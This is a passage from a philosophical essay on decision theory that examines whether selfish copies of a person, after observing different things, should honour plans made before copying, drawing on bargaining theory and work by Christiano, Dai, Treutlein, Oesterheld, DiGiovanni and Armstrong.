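To answer the objection, she has to believe that a simulation of this choice is more likely to serve a predictor that follows the stated rules than one that reverses them. If the two offer different prizes, she must also weight each probability by the money at stake. There is some reason to think the first predictor is more likely. Anyone who wants to forecast a choice has to simulate that choice, whereas the opposite predictor uses a person's behaviour in one game to settle her winnings in another, which is an odd thing to do. But this is a judgement about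 which predictors are likely to exist, and it doesn't follow from the fact that she might be simulated. Cooper and colleagues avoid the question because their model fixes in advance how each choice affects the payoff.

Neal sets aside a related worry, that the whole scenario might be a simulation with no real participant and no money. This possibility matters less, because neither choice makes a difference if there is nobody to help. Suppose she gives it a probability of 90% and divides the remaining 10% equally between being the real copy and being a simulation used for the stated purpose. One-boxing is still better by $49,950 in expectation. A predictor that rewards the opposite choice is a more serious problem, because her attempt to help would then leave the real copy worse off.

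## The view that copies should bargain as separate parties

A selfish copy who accepts that she may be simulated still has no reason to help the real one. Christiano suggests thinking of copies who want different things as different agents. Having been the same person yesterday gives them no special reason to help each other, but they can look for trades, as strangers with different aims often do. On this view, a copy should accept a deal if it serves her present aims better than no deal would.

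Some economists already view a single life this way. In *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, Jamison and Wegener propose that people regard their future selves as separate persons, so a choice between now and later is literally a strategic interaction among several agents. Unlike most bargainers, copies cannot talk to each other, so they can only agree on terms that each can work out alone and expect the other to work out too. We assume for now that each copy can trust the other to keep the deal.

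### Deals that help both copies

The discussion of Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* includes an example in which a machine is about to copy an egoist. Afterwards, one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the 2 units for the other. But the copy is an egoist too, so she takes the 1 unit. The egoist would therefore want to become some other kind of agent before she is copied.

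Now suppose that both copies face this choice. The table shows what one copy gets.

| | The other copy gives | The other copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| She gives | 2 | 0 |
| She keeps | 3 | 1 |

Each copy gets 1 more by keeping, whatever the other does, so two selfish followers of CDT both keep and get 1 each. If both give, they get 2 each. Each copy prefers this reciprocal deal to no deal, even without caring about the other. The egoist also wanted this deal before the copying.

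A commenter on LessWrong described a variant of Nesov's coin toss. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks Ana for $100. It then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. After heads, paying $100 earns her nothing, because her prize depends on what she would have done after tails. In effect, the Ana who sees heads and the Ana who would have seen tails can each pay $100 so that the other receives $10,000. If she would pay in both cases, she is certain to gain $9,900, and if she would pay in neither, she gets $0.

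The commenter took this as a sign that it is more rational to care about the selves one might have been, and could not think of an opposite case, in which someone who doesn't care is certain to get more. Another participant agreed that never caring is untenable, but thought that caring only in cases like this one would be "an unprincipled fudge". The bargaining view gives Ana a principled reason to treat the cases differently. She pays when paying is her side of a deal that leaves her better off, and refuses in Nesov's original game, where paying is not part of such a deal.

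Ana's trading partner in this game may not exist, since the coin lands only one way and the predictor doesn't have to simulate the other outcome. But she can gain from the deal without believing that the other Ana exists, because whichever Ana is real ends up with the $9,900.

### When only one copy can help

In the original copying example, only one copy has a choice. She loses 1 unit if she gives, and the other copy has nothing to offer in return. Similarly, pressing the button costs Ana's copy in the red room $10, and the copy in the blue room has no button. A selfish copy would not agree to these one-way transfers on any terms. In both cases, the bargaining view implies the same choice as the view that each copy should act on what she now knows.

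Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies bargaining among agents who cannot communicate but whose choices are correlated. In one example, the first player can give up 1 unit to provide the second with 3. The second player cannot help the first, and its only alternative to acting selfishly would hurt them both. One proposal is to put the players' utilities on a common scale, according to how much they vary, and then maximise the sum. Under this proposal, the first player should make the sacrifice, because the total rises by 2. Treutlein rejects the proposal because a rational player who expects to lose from a compromise won't join it.

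Treutlein applies this test to updateless players too, but they judge their gains by their prior beliefs. Before Ana sees any walls, she expects to gain $45 on average from a plan to press the button, so she passes the test by that standard. The plan fails under the bargaining view only because that view defines gains from the standpoint after observation. The view therefore cannot be used to show that this standpoint is the right one, and someone who prefers the earlier standpoint will see no reason to bargain.

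A one-way transfer can still be part of a larger deal. Suppose the two copies expect to be in the same situation tomorrow night, with a fresh draw for the rooms. They could agree that whoever is in the red room each night presses the button. The copy in the red room tonight loses $10 now but expects to gain $45 tomorrow, so she comes out $35 ahead on average. If tonight is the last night, she has no reason to agree.

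Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that you can benefit from helping agents who cannot help you back, because your choice may be correlated with the choices of others who can help you, even if you can't help them. For example, suppose three copies are in three rooms arranged in a circle, each with a button that takes $10 from her and gives $100 to the copy in the next room. No two of them can trade with each other, but if all three press, each ends up $90 ahead. The copy in Ana's red room can't benefit this way, because nobody has a button that would help her.

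### When a deal decides which copies exist

Christiano's transparent-box case looks like another one-way transfer, but it raises a further problem. If every copy keeps to leave/leave, no real copy ever sees an empty box, so there is no real copy to compensate for passing up the $1,000 in that situation. If the deal fails, no real copy sees a full box.

One participant in the discussion of Christiano's post pointed out that if the copy at the empty box leaves the small box, copies who see a full box become more likely to exist but shouldn't expect a better future. A selfish evidential reasoner at the full box does value leave/leave at $5,000, but that figure reflects which copies would exist rather than a transfer of money between existing people.

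Bargaining theory usually starts with a fixed list of parties and compares what each gets with and without a deal. Here, which parties exist depends on the deal. We could count "the real copy who sees a full box" as a party who gets nothing if she doesn't exist. Leave/leave then gives her $10,000 and costs "the real copy who sees an empty box" $1,000, so it is a one-way transfer. Or we could count only the copies who exist either way. These are the two simulated copies, whose money is worthless whatever happens, so no selfish party gains or loses. But before anyone looks, there is one real Ana under either policy, and leave/leave makes her $9,000 richer.

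The copies can't compromise either. If the copy at the empty box agreed to leave the small box some of the time, a real copy would see an empty box less often, and so would take the $1,000 less often. Any amount of cooperation would therefore lower her expected winnings if she is selfish. If the predictor makes a mistake, a real copy may see an empty box even under leave/leave, but no other real copy would then have $10,000 to pay her.

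### Finding terms that both copies accept

When both copies can help but one has more to give, they have to settle how much each should do. Suppose that if copy A helps fully, A loses 1 unit and B gains 3, and if B helps fully, B loses 0.2 and A gains 0.5. Before observation, a person who cared equally about both copies would want both to help fully, since each copy's help produces a larger gain than loss. But A would then lose 0.5 overall while B gained 2.8, so A refuses the deal.

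Now suppose B helps fully and A helps to degree x, which could be a share of her full help or the probability that she gives it. A then gains 0.5 − x and B gains 3x − 0.2, so both do better than with no deal if x is between about 0.07 and 0.5. Within that range, A prefers a lower x and B prefers a higher one.

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get with no deal. In this example, the product is

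(0.5 − x) × (3x − 0.2),

which is highest when x is about 0.28. A then gains about 0.22 and B about 0.65.

The table compares this with other terms. B helps fully in every row except the first.

| Terms | A's help (x) | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal gains | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Nash solution | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
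| The most A could give without losing | 0.50 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Best plan before observation | 1.00 | −0.50 | 2.80 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. A could get at most 0.5, if B helped and A did not, and B could get at most 3. Each receives about 29% of its maximum.

Treutlein favours the Nash solution, partly because it follows from a short list of plausible conditions. No other available outcome would make one party better off and none worse off. The solution stays the same if we measure one party's utility in different units, swap the parties' names, or remove options that the parties would have rejected. It also emerges from models in which people take turns making offers and are worse off the longer they take to agree. Treutlein argues that agents who can't communicate are therefore more likely to settle on it independently.

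This argument seems stronger for copies than for strangers, because copies have the same education and weigh arguments in the same way. But each copy also knows which position she is in. A would do better with equal gains and B with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so each might be more easily persuaded by arguments for the rule that favours her. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* raises a related doubt about whether agents in asymmetric situations face relevantly similar decisions.

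Treutlein also shows that requiring a deal to be stable does not determine its terms. The argument uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which each party's act has the best expected outcome given what that act indicates about what the others do. Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. In our example, doing nothing is the ordinary equilibrium, so any x between about 0.07 and 0.5 could be stable if the copies had suitable beliefs. Each copy's beliefs depend on what she expects the other to conclude, and the other is trying to work out the same thing about her. Treutlein sees this circularity as a reason to look to bargaining theory.

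### Doubts about whether the other copy exists

Treutlein also models agents who, unlike A and B so far, are unsure which other agents exist and what they want. Each agent learns her own position, then uses her resulting beliefs about the others to weigh what she would gain and lose from a compromise. If she is certain that everyone else shares her position, she has nobody to trade with.

Suppose each of our copies gives probability p to the other's existence and bears the loss from helping whether or not the other exists. A now expects to gain 0.5p − x, and B expects to gain 3px − 0.2. A therefore offers less help, while B needs more for the deal to be worthwhile. If p is 50%, both expect to gain only if x is between about 0.13 and 0.25. If p is below about 37%, no deal is possible.

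Doubt about who else exists reduces the gains from trade in two ways, because it makes each copy less willing to give and makes what she gives less valuable to the other. Treutlein describes a similar "double decrease" in an example where two types of agent divide resources between their aims. As the probability each type assigns to the other falls, the gains fall roughly with its square, though more slowly if extra resources lose their value faster. A copy who has seen something that only a simulation would contain may have serious doubts about who else exists, and so may find few deals worth making.

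### How much each copy should count

Another way to settle the terms is to give each copy a weight and have both maximise the same weighted sum of their gains. Treutlein shows why both should use the same weights. If one party gives up a lot to provide a small benefit, and another could provide the same benefit by giving up less, they can rearrange who does what so that both gain.

But weights cannot pick out a moderate deal between A and B. B gains 3 units for each unit A gives up. If A's weight is less than three times B's, the weighted sum is highest when A helps fully, and she loses 0.5. If her weight is more than three times B's, the sum is highest when she gives no help, and B loses 0.2. If it is exactly three times B's, every value of x gives the same sum. Oesterheld finds the same problem in an example where three people with different tastes divide vanilla and strawberry cake. No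 set of weights reliably leaves all three better off. The copies therefore have to choose an outcome first, for example with the Nash solution, and then work out which weights are consistent with it.

Setting weights between strangers also requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's. Oesterheld considers setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but objects that a millionaire who compromised with a beggar this way would spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get little in return. Comparing utility between copies of one person is easier, since a dollar or a stubbed toe probably matters about as much to one as to the other. But A objects to full help because she would lose by it, and knowing how much B would gain does not remove that objection unless she cares about B.

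A would only have to value a unit for B at more than about 18% of a unit for herself to prefer full help from both copies to no deal. If she valued it at more than a third, she would help even if B did nothing for her.

The number of copies can matter too. Treutlein describes three players who can share 1 unit of extra utility, two of whom have the same aim. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution devotes half the unit to the shared aim and half to the third player's. The Nash solution devotes two thirds to the shared aim because two players want it, and Treutlein thinks this is fairer. The Nash split is less clearly fair when the players are copies, because a predictor could give one copy's aims more influence by running a second simulation of her, even though that simulation might add nothing to what she wants.

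One commenter on LessWrong thought a very intelligent agent would avoid these problems. Before observing anything, it would rewrite itself to maximise a weighted sum of all its copies' selfish aims, with each copy's weight equal to the agent's prior probability of being that copy. The copies would then all want the same thing and would hardly need to trade. Another commenter replied that an agent might not know that it had copies, or might need an outside device to reprogram itself and so have to make observations first. People can't rewrite their aims at will, so their copies would still have to agree on terms.

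### Information that destroys a deal

A similar problem arises in insurance. In 1971, Jack Hirshleifer showed that information can make everyone worse off if it arrives before people can agree to share a risk. Suppose a storm will ruin one of two farmers' crops, and each is equally likely to be the victim. Before the forecast, both would gladly agree to share whatever survives. If the forecast comes first, the farmer whose crop is safe has no reason to share, so the forecast prevents them from insuring each other. Both farmers would have paid beforehand to delay it, just as Ana would pay for a blindfold.

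Oesterheld gives an example in which information reduces the gains from a deal without eliminating them. Two players will soon control a machine that makes either vanilla or strawberry cake, but they don't yet know which. One prefers strawberry and the other prefers vanilla, and each values a portion of her favourite flavour at 2 and a portion of the other flavour at 1. Each will be able to send some cake to herself or 20% more to the other player. If the two flavours are equally likely, the possible arrangements have the following values.

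| Arrangement | Average for each before they know the flavour | Strawberry lover, if it is vanilla | Vanilla lover, if it is vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps her own cake | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| All cake goes to the player who likes it more | 2.2 | 0 | 4.4 |

Before they know the flavour, both players prefer the last arrangement. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover would lose from it. Both can still gain by sending each other cake, which is now the Nash solution. Learning the flavour before they have a binding agreement cuts each player's average gain from 0.7 to 0.3. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to the arrangement they both preferred at first, before they learn the flavour.

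In 1983, Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson gave economists a precise way to describe such cases. They distinguished plans that are efficient before people learn their private information from plans that are efficient afterwards. A plan is efficient at a given stage if no available alternative would be better for some people and worse for none, as they judge it at that stage. The later test counts every position a person might turn out to be in. A plan that passes the earlier test also passes the later one, because a person would prefer, before knowing her position, any alternative that was better for her in one position and no worse in the others.

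Full help from both A and B is the best plan before observation, and even afterwards no other terms are better for both of them. A still objects that she would do better with no deal at all, which can be true even when the plan is efficient.

Caliendo and Findley studied people whose preferences change over time, so that their later selves are in conflict. They found that the first self's preferred plan may leave every self better off than the conflict would, in some applications with as few as three selves. Such a person can then defend her original plan to each later self without asking any of them to sacrifice anything.

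### How much of the benefit comes from mutual gains

In the discussion of Christiano's post, participants disagreed about how often copies are in this fortunate position. One objected to stopping our future selves' values from changing, arguing that if those selves are separate agents, this looks like brainwashing them to agree with us, and that respecting their preferences would be a better basis for cooperation. Another largely agreed but thought the transparent boxes were an unusually clear exception, because a person's values before looking are a reasonable compromise among the people she might become, and keeping them is a way to carry out important "win-win trades".

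A third participant thought that such trades account for only a small fraction of the benefit of fixing one's values in advance. If two future selves can both gain from a trade, they are probably similar enough to make it by correlated choice, as long as they follow EDT. Beyond such trades, fixing one's values would change which selves are likely to exist, which those selves may not care about. It would also impose one-way transfers from selves who are well placed to help to selves who are well placed to receive help, which would predictably harm some selves. The participant still approved of fixing one's values.

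The fraction of the benefit that selfish copies can secure by bargaining varies widely across the examples in this section. When both copies in Dai's example have a choice, they can secure all of it, because a deal between them does as well as the original person could have wished. Between A and B, the best plan produces a total gain of 2.3, while the Nash solution produces about 0.87 and no terms that A would accept produce more than 1.3. With Ana's single button or Christiano's transparent boxes, selfish copies can't secure any of the benefit. The third participant is therefore right about the transparent boxes, but in general the fraction depends on how evenly the chances to help are divided between the copies.

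A person who expected to become A and B would have good reason not to rely on bargaining. Each copy would gain an average of 1.15 from the best plan but only about 0.43 from the Nash solution, so she would give up as much as 0.72 per copy to make sure that both kept her present concern for both of them. The best plan would leave A 0.5 worse off than no deal, but A would not object, because she would still care about B's gain.

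## Does observation change what a copy wants, or only what it believes?

A person only needs to protect her concern for both copies if the copies would otherwise lose it. Christiano thinks they would, and compares them to a creature whose aims change every midnight. It tries to create beauty on Monday and happiness on Tuesday. It isn't irrational to drop Monday's projects on Tuesday, although on Monday it would have liked to prevent the change. A copy who sees which one she is changes in the same way, but because of information rather than the time of day.

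The rival view is that the copy's aims stay the same and she has only learned who she is. Christiano tests this view with three cases.

### The bell and the two cities

At 7 a.m. Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8. She will stub her toe in one of the two cases, ringing or silence, and at 7 she doesn't mind which. At 8:01, having heard the bell, she would much rather the Ana in the silent world stubbed her toe. The natural explanation is that her preferences are the same and only her beliefs have changed: she has learned that the silent world isn't real, so a stubbed toe there hurts nobody.

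In the second case, a machine copies Ana at 7 and sends the copies to two cities, and the bell will ring in only one city. Neither copy knows which city she is in, so again neither minds where the toe gets stubbed. The copy who hears the bell then wants it to happen in the other city. She can say that she always cared about "me" and didn't know which copy that was. She can't explain the change by saying that the other Ana isn't real, because she knew all along that both copies exist.

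In the third case, Ana has not yet been copied but knows what the machine is about to do. There is only one of her, so she can't be unsure which copy she is, and she cares about both of the people she will become. By 8:01 each copy cares mainly about one of them. Christiano concludes that Ana's concern narrowed at some point between the copying and the bell.

Christiano sees no reason to think there was a fact about which copy Ana would become that she could have been unsure about. A similar question arises in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a person who makes a measurement branches into successors who see different results. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that such a person needs a principle of rational choice but doesn't need to be uncertain about which successor she will be. Schwarz points out that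 a complete description of someone's future can include waking up both on Mars and on Venus. If Ana knows that she will wake in both cities, she may have nothing more to find out.

Schwarz also mentions David Lewis's suggestion that such cases involve two persons. If two persons have shared Ana's body from the start, "which one am I?" might have an answer even before the copying. But they would have shared every thought until then, so it is hard to see how either could have wanted something for herself alone.

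### A fixed want that points to different people

A better version of the rival reading doesn't need any fact about whom Ana will become. In this version she has one constant want, "let me do well", and what would satisfy it depends on who has it. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They have the same belief but want different things if they come from different countries. We also don't usually say that someone's preferences have changed when she loses a bet and would rather not pay.

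Christiano accepts that one can say either that Ana's preferences change, or that they stay the same but refer to something like "the real me", whose meaning changes. He says, "It all amounts to the same thing."

Many choices are the same whether observation changes what a copy believes or what she wants. The copy in the red room refuses to press her button either way, and either way Ana would have liked to bind her the night before. Nesov's coin toss shows why the two explanations can be impossible to tell apart. After tails, the benefit of paying is P × w × $10,000, where P is the probability Ana gives to heads and w is how much she cares about what happens to her after heads. She refuses to pay if seeing tails reduces P to zero, and also if it leaves P at one half but reduces w to zero. Her choice depends only on the product, so we can't tell from it whether P or w changed.

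In an interview with Robert Wiblin, transcribed as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano extends the point to updateless choice in general. He says most of the disagreement is about how to use the word "right". Most causal theorists would already bind themselves to the better policy if they could, and object only to calling the resulting acts right. He allows that some of the disagreement may be about facts. For example, people differ on how seriously a hitchhiker at the cash machine should take the possibility that she is only a figure in the driver's mind.

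### Who counts as "me"

The rival reading is harder to defend when two people both say they care only about themselves but choose differently. Armstrong's theory gives an example. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one woman if it lands heads, or two women in identical rooms if it lands tails. The possible women are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and after heads each is equally likely to be the one created. Every woman who exists is offered a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. They all reason alike and know they will all make the same choice.

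Armstrong's anthropic decision theory uses only the odds of the coin, the link between the women's choices, and what they care about. It doesn't ask how likely each woman should think tails is, which is where most treatments of such cases begin and what leads to the dispute between halfing and thirding. If each woman buys at £x, the results are as follows.

| What each woman cares about | Expected value of buying | Most she will pay |
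|---|---|---|
| The total gain of all the women | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| The average gain of the women | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, with no interest in a world where she wasn't created | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 |
| Herself, but treating whoever exists after heads as herself | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |

In the third row, from Sleeping Beauty's perspective, there is a one in four chance that the coin lands heads and the machine creates her, in which case she loses x. It is equally likely that the coin lands heads and the machine creates Snow White, which doesn't matter to Sleeping Beauty. In the remaining half of cases, the coin lands tails and she gains 1 − x. In the fourth row, she also counts Snow White's loss after heads, because Snow White would have been psychologically identical to her.

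At 60p, one of these selfish women buys the coupon and the other does not. They agree about the coin and the rooms, but differ over whether the other woman would have been "me" in a world where only that woman exists. Armstrong thinks we should work out a useful concept of identity from people's preferences, rather than deduce their preferences from a theory of identity. If so, "I always cared about me" doesn't explain what a copy wants, because we have to know what she wants before we can tell whom "me" includes.

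Armstrong's results for selfish women have weaker support than the others. Unselfish copies share their aims, so an earlier self could commit them to a price. Selfish copies don't, so Armstrong has to assume that two problems with the same linked choices and the same payoffs require the same decision, and a causal theorist may reject that assumption. The women in the example also never find out which of them they are, so the prices show how much depends on whom they care about, but not that finding out would change whom they care about.

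### A later self with the same values

If a copy's concern doesn't narrow, then on Christiano's account she has no objection to the original plan. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, argues that she may still have no reason to follow it. He treats a person's earlier and later selves as separate decision-makers even if they value the same things, because they have different evidence. Someone looking into transparent boxes can agree with her earlier self that having $1 million would be good. But she can see whether the money is there, and nothing she does now makes it more likely to be there.

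DiGiovanni illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker. In the example, the hitchhiker's mother, who values her child's life as much as the child does, finds her child and the driver safely in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Although she shares the hitchhiker's values completely, she has no reason to burn the money.

If DiGiovanni is right, a person who wants to secure the best plan should bind her later behaviour, because neither protecting her concern nor intending to follow the plan will be enough. An intention to go to the gym usually lasts until the evening because the person still has some wish to go. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone could work up a similar wish to leave money in a box she can see is full.

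This disagreement matters less when both copies exist. DiGiovanni's view also implies that a copy in the red room who cares about both copies should press her button, because pressing it sends $100 to someone she cares about. The two accounts imply different choices only if the benefit occurs in a world that the chooser's evidence has ruled out.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Dai's 2011 post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes three ways one might design a selfish agent. The first agent values only what it perceives, such as its own pleasure. The second has fixed aims about the world, which include a detailed description of one individual, written when the agent was made. The third starts out caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

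Agents of the first and third designs refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The first rules out heads once it learns the coin landed tails, and the third stops caring about what would have happened after heads. An agent of the second design pays if it chooses updatelessly, because its description picks out the same individual whichever way the coin lands, and it still counts the $10,000.

Christiano's copies resemble the third design. The first design is close to the rival reading, because its rule never changes and only its evidence does. Agents of both designs would want someone to rebuild them before the toss. So even if observation changes only what a selfish agent believes, the agent can still want a different way of choosing.

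The second design avoids the conflict between copies if the description of Ana was written before the copying, because it then fits both copies equally well. Each copy would care about both, and the copy in the red room would press. A description written afterwards that mentioned the colour of the walls would keep the copies opposed permanently. Dai notes that people can't have started out with this design, because nobody is born with a detailed self-description in the brain. They might have turned themselves into such agents later.

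### Freezing and rewinding

Suppose the copy in the red room comes to think that her concern shrank when she saw the walls, and that she can now change her aims. She could freeze them, so that nothing she sees later narrows them further, or restore them to what they were the night before.

If she freezes her aims, she still keeps her $10 tonight. She benefits later if the machine copies her again tomorrow, because both of her successors will go on caring about each other. If she rewinds her aims, she presses the button tonight. Dai expects an agent of the third design to freeze, since it judges the options by its present aims. A human might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and undo it, but it isn't clear how far back to rewind. Someone who rewinds to the time before her first observation is no longer selfish at all. Dai also mentions letting one's aims keep changing, and doesn't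 choose among the three options.

Dai pursued this point in the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. Suppose DiGiovanni isn't yet persuaded by updateless choice, but resolves that if he ever is, he will adopt the standpoint he has today. If he is later persuaded, he could reflect that he would have made the same resolution at fifteen if he had known about the idea. It was only an accident that he didn't, so why not act as though he had made it then?

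DiGiovanni answered that he had no mistake to correct, because he is not in the position of an imagined predecessor choosing between plans. Dai also found it odd that if agents can modify themselves to stop updating, nearly all future agents will descend from ones that did, so hardly anyone will choose the way DiGiovanni recommends. DiGiovanni replied that those agents, unlike him, will have had predecessors who bound them.

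If he could, Christiano would keep caring about all the copies after learning which one he was, but he sees no particular reason to undo earlier changes in what he cares about. This distinction can be defended. Someone who prevents her aims from changing does it for people she cares about now, whereas restoring her old aims would mean making a sacrifice for people she has stopped caring about, which her present aims give her no reason to do. A copy who has already seen the red walls is too late to prevent the change, though Christiano thinks ordinary moral arguments could still persuade such a copy to be fairly generous to the others.

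### How much concern is enough

An agent with Dai's third design stops caring about some people completely after an observation, but a copy may only care about them less. Suppose a dollar for her counterpart is again worth w to her, and she keeps the even odds she started with. A policy that costs her C dollars and gives her counterpart B dollars is then worth 0.5 × w × B − 0.5 × C to her. She follows it if w is greater than C/B.

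In Nesov's game, she pays $100 for a prize of $10,000, so w need only be above 0.01. If the prize were $101, w would have to be above about 0.99. Ana's button requires a w above 0.1. A copy who values her counterpart's dollar at 50 cents would press the button and pay in Nesov's original game, but she would refuse to pay for the $101 prize. The threshold rises in proportion to the odds against the outcome she would be paying for. If the chance of heads were one in ten, Nesov's original game would require a w above 0.09.

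A small loss of concern therefore creates some conflict with her earlier plan but does little damage. If w falls from 1 to 0.9, she turns down only policies whose benefit is less than about 1.11 times the cost, and these were never worth much. She loses 50 cents on average by refusing the $101 prize, whereas refusing the $10,000 prize would lose her $4,950.

The weight can have several sources. Ana might plan to give half of any money to charity and spend the rest on herself. If she values a dollar given as much as a dollar spent, then a dollar that goes to her counterpart is worth 50 cents to her, even if she doesn't care about her counterpart's comfort, because her counterpart would give half of it to charity.

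### Caring about worlds that are not real

A dollar for charity does the same good whichever copy gives it away. In the two cities, an unselfish Christiano would pay $1 to give his counterpart $2 both before and after hearing the bell, so the copies have no conflict. The single city is harder because, once the bell has rung, an unselfish Ana might care only about everyone in the world where it rang, or she might still care about people in the silent world too, which she now believes isn't real. Christiano thinks a rational mind could do either, and that most people are at least drawn to the first.

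The table shows whether she would give up $1 so that her counterpart gets $2. In the single-city case, a predictor arranges the transfer.

| What she cares about after the bell | Two cities, both copies real | One city, other outcome ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Only what happens to her | No | No |
| Everyone in the real world | Yes | No |
| Everyone, including people in worlds she has ruled out | Yes | Yes |

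Someone in the middle row who wanted Nesov's prize for charity would refuse to pay after tails, even though before the toss she would have wanted to commit to paying. The belief reading fits her well, because she can say that she cared about the real world all along and has now learned which world that is. The two-city case doesn't count against her, because she would help the other copy if there were one.

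It is unclear whether any agent could fit the last row. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* calls concern for other realities one doesn't believe in "just a formal trick". It argues that people care about something only if they feel at some level that it is real, so a defender of paying should say openly that the other branches exist, or make some other claim about what reality is like. In a comment, Dai recalled that *Towards a New Decision Theory* had allowed for direct preferences about mathematical structures, which wouldn't need to exist physically.

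Christiano's own answer relies on doubt about which world is real. Perhaps the other world doesn't exist, or perhaps ours doesn't and somebody in a real world is thinking about us. This gives even a person who accepts the objection some reason to pay, but it does so by changing what she believes, as the argument that she may be simulated does, and not by making her care about a world she has fully ruled out. A small doubt is enough with Nesov's prizes, but with the $101 prize she must think it nearly 50% likely that the heads world is the real one.

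The last row is hardest to defend when a mathematical fact replaces the coin. One can believe that every possible world exists, but Dai remarks in the same comment that it seems to make no sense to say that impossible worlds exist. An agent who still pays after checking that a number isn't prime has to care about what would have happened if the number had been prime.

### Does fixing a later self's values wrong her?

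If Ana can stop her copies from becoming selfish, she decides what two other people will care about. The participant who compared this to brainwashing thought it showed too little respect for them. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* made a similar objection about growing up. Would you want your ten-year-old self to have been able to lock in your values? People tend to describe a change in their aims as discovering who they should be, and they usually know more afterwards.

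Christiano agrees that a creature whose aims change should generally respect its earlier and later selves, much as it respects other agents. He leans towards being generous about how human values have shifted over past millennia, since we could have been in those people's place, and is more cautious about new kinds of change. He doubts that preventing value change in general is worthwhile unless it requires very little sacrifice.

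The copies are an exception because the agent already cares about both of them before she is copied. Christiano thinks that if your aims were about to turn into either A or B at random, it would be worth giving something up to have them turn into a suitable mixture of the two instead. For someone about to be copied, A is concern for one copy and B is concern for the other, so her present concern for both is already that mixture, and she can keep it by leaving her aims unchanged.

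The comparison with a ten-year-old also seems weak here. A child's values change partly because she learns what friendship or work is like, which bears on what is worth wanting, whereas the copy in the red room has learned only the colour of a wall. If she had woken in the blue room, she would have come to favour the other side just as strongly, so her new preference is hard to see as a discovery. This supports preventing the change before anyone looks. If nobody prevented it, the copy in the red room is now a person with selfish aims, and restoring her old aims would mean overriding her current ones.

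## Can copies that saw different things rely on each other?

If nothing stops the copies from becoming selfish, they have to rely on deals, and a deal is only useful if both copies keep it. Suppose again that each room has a button that takes $10 from the copy in it and gives $100 to the other copy.

A selfish follower of CDT doesn't press, because her choice has no effect on what the other copy does. But a selfish follower of EDT may keep the deal and press if her choice is strong enough evidence about what the other copy, who thinks the way she does, will do.

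### How strong the correlation must be

Suppose helping costs a copy c, and she gains b if the other copy helps. Under EDT, she helps if

[P(other helps | she helps) − P(other helps | she doesn't)] × b > c.

In other words, her helping must add more than c/b to the probability that the other copy helps. In Dai's copying example, where helping costs 1 unit and gives 2, it must add more than 0.5. With the two buttons, it need only add more than 0.1.

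If the copies are equally likely to help, this rise equals the correlation coefficient between their choices. The correlation can be low even if the copies nearly always make the same choice. If each independently helps 97.5% of the time, their choices match about 95% of the time, but neither choice is evidence about the other, so a selfish copy does better by not helping. To rely on the correlation, she needs reason to think that if she broke the deal, the other copy would too.

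When a deal is unequal, one copy needs a higher correlation than the other to keep it. In the earlier example, if A helps fully, she loses 1 unit and B gains 3. If B helps fully, she loses 0.2 and A gains 0.5. Under the Nash solution, A gives about 28% of her full help. She keeps this deal only if the rise is above about 0.57, while B keeps it if the rise is above about 0.24. If the rise is 0.4, A would break the deal, but both would keep one in which she gave between 17% and 20% of her full help. Below about 0.37, no deal exists that both would keep. The same limits apply when each copy doubts whether the other exists, because she again counts only a fraction of the benefit.

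Correlation between the copies, however strong, is not enough to support a one-way transfer. If only the red room has a button, the copy there may be certain that the other copy would press it in her place, but she gains nothing from that. The same is true of a selfish copy at Christiano's empty box.

### Copies with different information

Two exact copies in identical rooms choose alike because they apply the same reasoning to the same information. Ana's copies see rooms of different colours, so the same reasoning could lead the one in a red room to press and the one in a blue room not to. The red-room copy's choice is evidence about the blue-room copy's choice only to the extent that their decisions don't depend on the colour.

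When each room has a button, the colour hardly matters, because the copies face the same problem with the rooms swapped. A copy who finds a good argument for breaking the deal should expect the other to find it too. A and B are less alike. A might break their deal because she would give up a lot and gain little, a reason B doesn't have. Her refusal would then be weak evidence about what B will do. Even copies in matching positions may decide differently if one has longer to think and finds an argument that the other misses.

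Participants in a LessWrong discussion disagreed about how this applies to the variant of Nesov's coin toss in which Ana can pay $100 after either result, and she wins $10,000 if she would have paid after the other result. One participant thought that Ana would pay if she followed EDT, because her choice is closely correlated with what she would have done after the other result. Another replied that she would have seen something different in that case, so the two choices need not be linked. Even a weak link is enough to make paying worthwhile, because paying only has to raise the probability of winning the $10,000 by more than one percentage point.

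In some games, copies need to choose differently. In one that Dai devised, one copy sees the number 1 and the other sees 2. Each must answer A or B, and each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. The copies want the same thing, so neither is tempted to break a deal. But if each assumes that the other will give the same answer she does, she expects to win nothing whichever answer she gives.

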